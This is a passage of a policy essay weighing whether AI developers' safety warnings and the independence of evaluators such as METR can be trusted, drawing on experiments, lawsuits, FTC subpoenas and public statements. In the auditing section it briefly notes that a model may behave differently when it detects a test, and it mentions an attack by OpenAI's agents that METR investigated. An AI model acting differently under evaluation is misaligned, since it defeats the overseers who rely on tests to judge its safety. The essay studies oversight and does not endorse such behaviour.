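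The executives' warnings in September had no obvious effect on opinion. Quinnipiac found that 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% viewed AI favourably in early October, up from 42% a month before, though a change that small may be chance.

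### Experiments on interested speakers

People discount claims from those with a stake in the matter, but often by the wrong amount. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 US doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigour and funding. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had paid for the trial, and they marked down rigorous trials as well as weak ones. A reader who ignores every safety test an AI company publishes makes the same mistake.

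A speaker who seems to argue against their own interest gains credibility. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, had students read arguments about the powers of the courts, attributed to either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded few readers that courts should be weaker, but was very persuasive when arguing that they should be stronger. A developer that asks for limits on itself may gain credibility in the same way. That credibility is warranted only if the limits would hurt the developer, and most listeners don't know whether they would.

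Disclosing a conflict of interest can worsen the problem it is meant to solve. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students estimated the value of coins in jars. They saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, so they relied on advisers who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 if the estimators did not know about the payment, and about $24 if they did. The estimators who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. They were less accurate than the estimators who did not know, and their advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the expected discount and partly because they felt that exaggerating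 was acceptable once the listener had been warned.

The students had no reputation to protect and no rivals to contradict them, so the effect may be weaker for a company that journalists and competitors watch closely. The result is still a reason not to treat disclosure as a complete remedy.

None of these experiments involved AI companies. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on extinction headlines varied the subject of the warning but not the speaker, so they don't measure how much people discount a warning because it comes from a developer. A direct test would show participants the same warning, attributed to a company, a professor or a government laboratory, and tell half of each group how the speaker might profit.

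### Officials who distrust the companies

Officials who distrust the companies reach opposite conclusions. Olson reports that some in the Trump administration oppose new rules because they fear the rules would give the frontier developers too much power. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), a White House official complains that the companies have not agreed on what they want, and says that if they find the situation so dire, they have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". That remark is a milder form of David Sacks's dare and has the same weakness.

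Others want strict rules written without the companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took this position furthest in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it.

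A pause can protect the leading developers' position whoever writes it, although the usual charge of regulatory capture hardly applies to this bill because no frontier developer asked for it. The list of precursor traits could remove that advantage by covering models already on sale, as Reason's headline suggests it would. The leaders and the businesses that use their models would then lose a great deal.

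Excluding the companies also does not remove the need for their knowledge. Someone has to decide whether a model has a precursor trait, and a new department would at first have few people able to test for one. It could hire testers from the developers, but critics would then complain about a revolving door.

In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. The ban is close to the speed limit that Dario Amodei proposed the same month, so a lawmaker who rejected every idea that Anthropic supports would have to reject Casar's too.

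### The objections to METR

METR, the evaluator at the centre of the dispute, is a non-profit that tests frontier models and investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Every company that signed the White House accord has promised some kind of outside check, so the standard METR sets may spread.

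Some objections concern personal ties. Curi reports that one of METR's lead investigators of the attack is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined only after the investigation had ended. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with a few of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

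The financial objections are less direct. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has never accepted payment from frontier developers for its evaluations. METR also refuses donations from their employees, but it accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Gyges estimates that these are worth millions of dollars.

METR also received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR from the start, but admits having no proof.

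METR says it tries to avoid conflicts of interest and discloses the rest in its reports. The test in its policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, applies this test to METR and eleven other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, asking how people would feel if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that inspect oil companies.

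The forum has published a standard for independence, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The forum's donors may also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

These ties could make a METR report too lenient, but they don't show that any report was. AI companies answer that the field is small and that their former employees are well placed to judge models. Barnes similarly says that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for AI companies, because safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how a company trains its models.

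### What an evaluator's report is worth

An evaluator's independence matters less if it has too few people. Anthropic employs thousands, while METR has told journalists that it employs about 35, and Gyges doubts that many of those 35 test models.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer's safeguards have a serious flaw. If an evaluator would find and report 80% of such flaws, and never reports one that does not exist, a clean report lowers the chance to about 5%. If friendship with the developer leads the evaluator to withhold half the flaws it finds, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 13%. The result is the same if the evaluator is honest but has too few staff to find more than 40% of flaws.

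A critical report from an evaluator with friends at the company deserves at least as much weight as one from a stranger, because such an evaluator has little reason to invent a flaw.

Outsiders also need to see the evidence. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with much uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the parts of METR's report that Anthropic had removed. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused because the information could help other developers. White acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The refusal protects Anthropic's trade secrets and may also slow the race between developers,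 so it is weak evidence of the company's motive. A government body with the legal right to read the full report could check it without publishing it.

### Assigned evaluators and public money

The best evidence for changing how evaluators are chosen and paid comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. For about half of 473 factories, auditors were instead assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and had their work checked through repeat measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

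Anthropic's June framework suggested something similar, with pooled funding and random assignment in high-stakes cases. The experiment supports the combination but does not show which part had the most effect. It is also much easier to repeat measurements on a chimney than on a model that may behave differently when it detects a test. Random assignment achieves little if all the available evaluators share the same donors and former employers.

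Using commercial firms would increase the number of possible evaluators. Anthropic works with Accenture, and the defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI for clients, but both firms sell other AI services and may want to keep developers as partners or customers. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals would be keen to find faults, but few developers would give a competitor enough access to find them.

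With public funding, evaluators would not need to please developers or their investors. They would depend instead on a government, which may prefer a weak inspector, so a budget fixed for several years would help. Funding would not address Gyges's last objection, that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Preventing that would require a law that gives evaluators a right of access.

### Subpoenas, lawsuits and share sales

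Law can also make a company's own statements more reliable by penalizing false ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic warned the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

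A subpoena can force a company to hand over internal documents, which would let officials compare what executives say privately with what they tell customers. A company that knows this has a reason not to promise safeguards it lacks. Receiving a subpoena does not mean that a company has done anything wrong.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

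The non-profits have a fair point, since a company that calls its product a threat to humanity has little reason to object when others believe it. But the suit makes it legally risky to give any warning, even a true one. If the suit succeeds, lawyers will advise executives to stop giving warnings, and the public may miss some honest ones. The FTC's approach is better in this respect because it poses less risk to people who tell the truth.

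Share sales bring a third kind of legal pressure. In October 2026, Anthropic filed its registration statement, the document US companies must submit before selling shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

Investors who lose money may sue over a risk that a company left out of its filing, but seldom over one that it exaggerated, so lawyers include every danger they can think of. Anthropic's warning to investors of existential risk is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A flattering factual claim carries more legal risk. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* takes its headline figure from the filing, and Anthropic could face lawsuits if the figure were wrong. For someone worried about AI that builds its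 successors, that figure is more informative than the warning.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the centre's three main charges:

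1. Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
2. It weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February by dropping its commitments to pause on its own.
3. It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The first charge describes a real tension, though Anthropic argues that a careful developer has to stay at the frontier. The second is accurate except for the statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly". The company announced the change and defended it in *TIME*. The third is partly right. Anthropic's leaked draft bill was weaker than its public proposals, but the company also backed state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

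The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The Center for AI Safety called them a rare coalition, and their views do differ widely. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US wants development to stop, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to speed it up. People this different are unlikely to share a bias, so their agreement is more informative. But they relied on much the same public facts, so each signature after the first few adds little evidence. Some signatories also have business interests, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts open models and is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Most of the professors have no such stake.

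The statement does not claim that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals. Max Tegmark signed it, and the institute he chairs had given Anthropic a slightly better grade than OpenAI that summer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, explains that both judgments can be right because a company can be the best available developer and still not be good enough.

Nate Soares, another signatory, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less carefully. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Anthropic could point to Amodei's call for a law that would slow every developer. Soares would want more, and he complains that Amodei changed the subject when an interviewer asked him in September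 whether AI could kill all humans.

Anthropic had already answered similar criticism in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes the company saying it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about the risks. Anthropic also cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. The claim about safeguards compares Anthropic with its competitors, so critics can accept it and still think that none of them is safe enough. The policy is also a weaker defence than it was before February.

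### Bengio's appeal to employees

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, addressed the companies' staff in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), published on 8 October. He argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the goal of shipping the next model. He notes that Amodei and Sam Altman gave speeches much like his own at the UN Security Council, but says that they have not acted like people who believe they have a choice. He also rejects each company's claim that it must develop the technology first because no one else would use it morally.

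Bengio admits that he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. An employee can sincerely underestimate a danger for the same reason. Bengio also has an interest of his own, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI with more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. He tells his readers that it needs people like them.

Whether his advice would reduce the danger depends on who replaces the people who leave. A departure has little effect on a company that can easily hire equally careful researchers. A company that can't may have to slow down, or it may carry on with a less careful team. Bengio acknowledges that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack.

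Some employees who leave could work for outside evaluators, as one Anthropic employee did by moving to METR. That would give evaluators the expertise they need but also create more of the ties that Gyges and Bak-Coleman object to. Requiring former employees to wait before assessing their old company would reduce the conflict, and they could still use their expertise to assess its competitors in the meantime.
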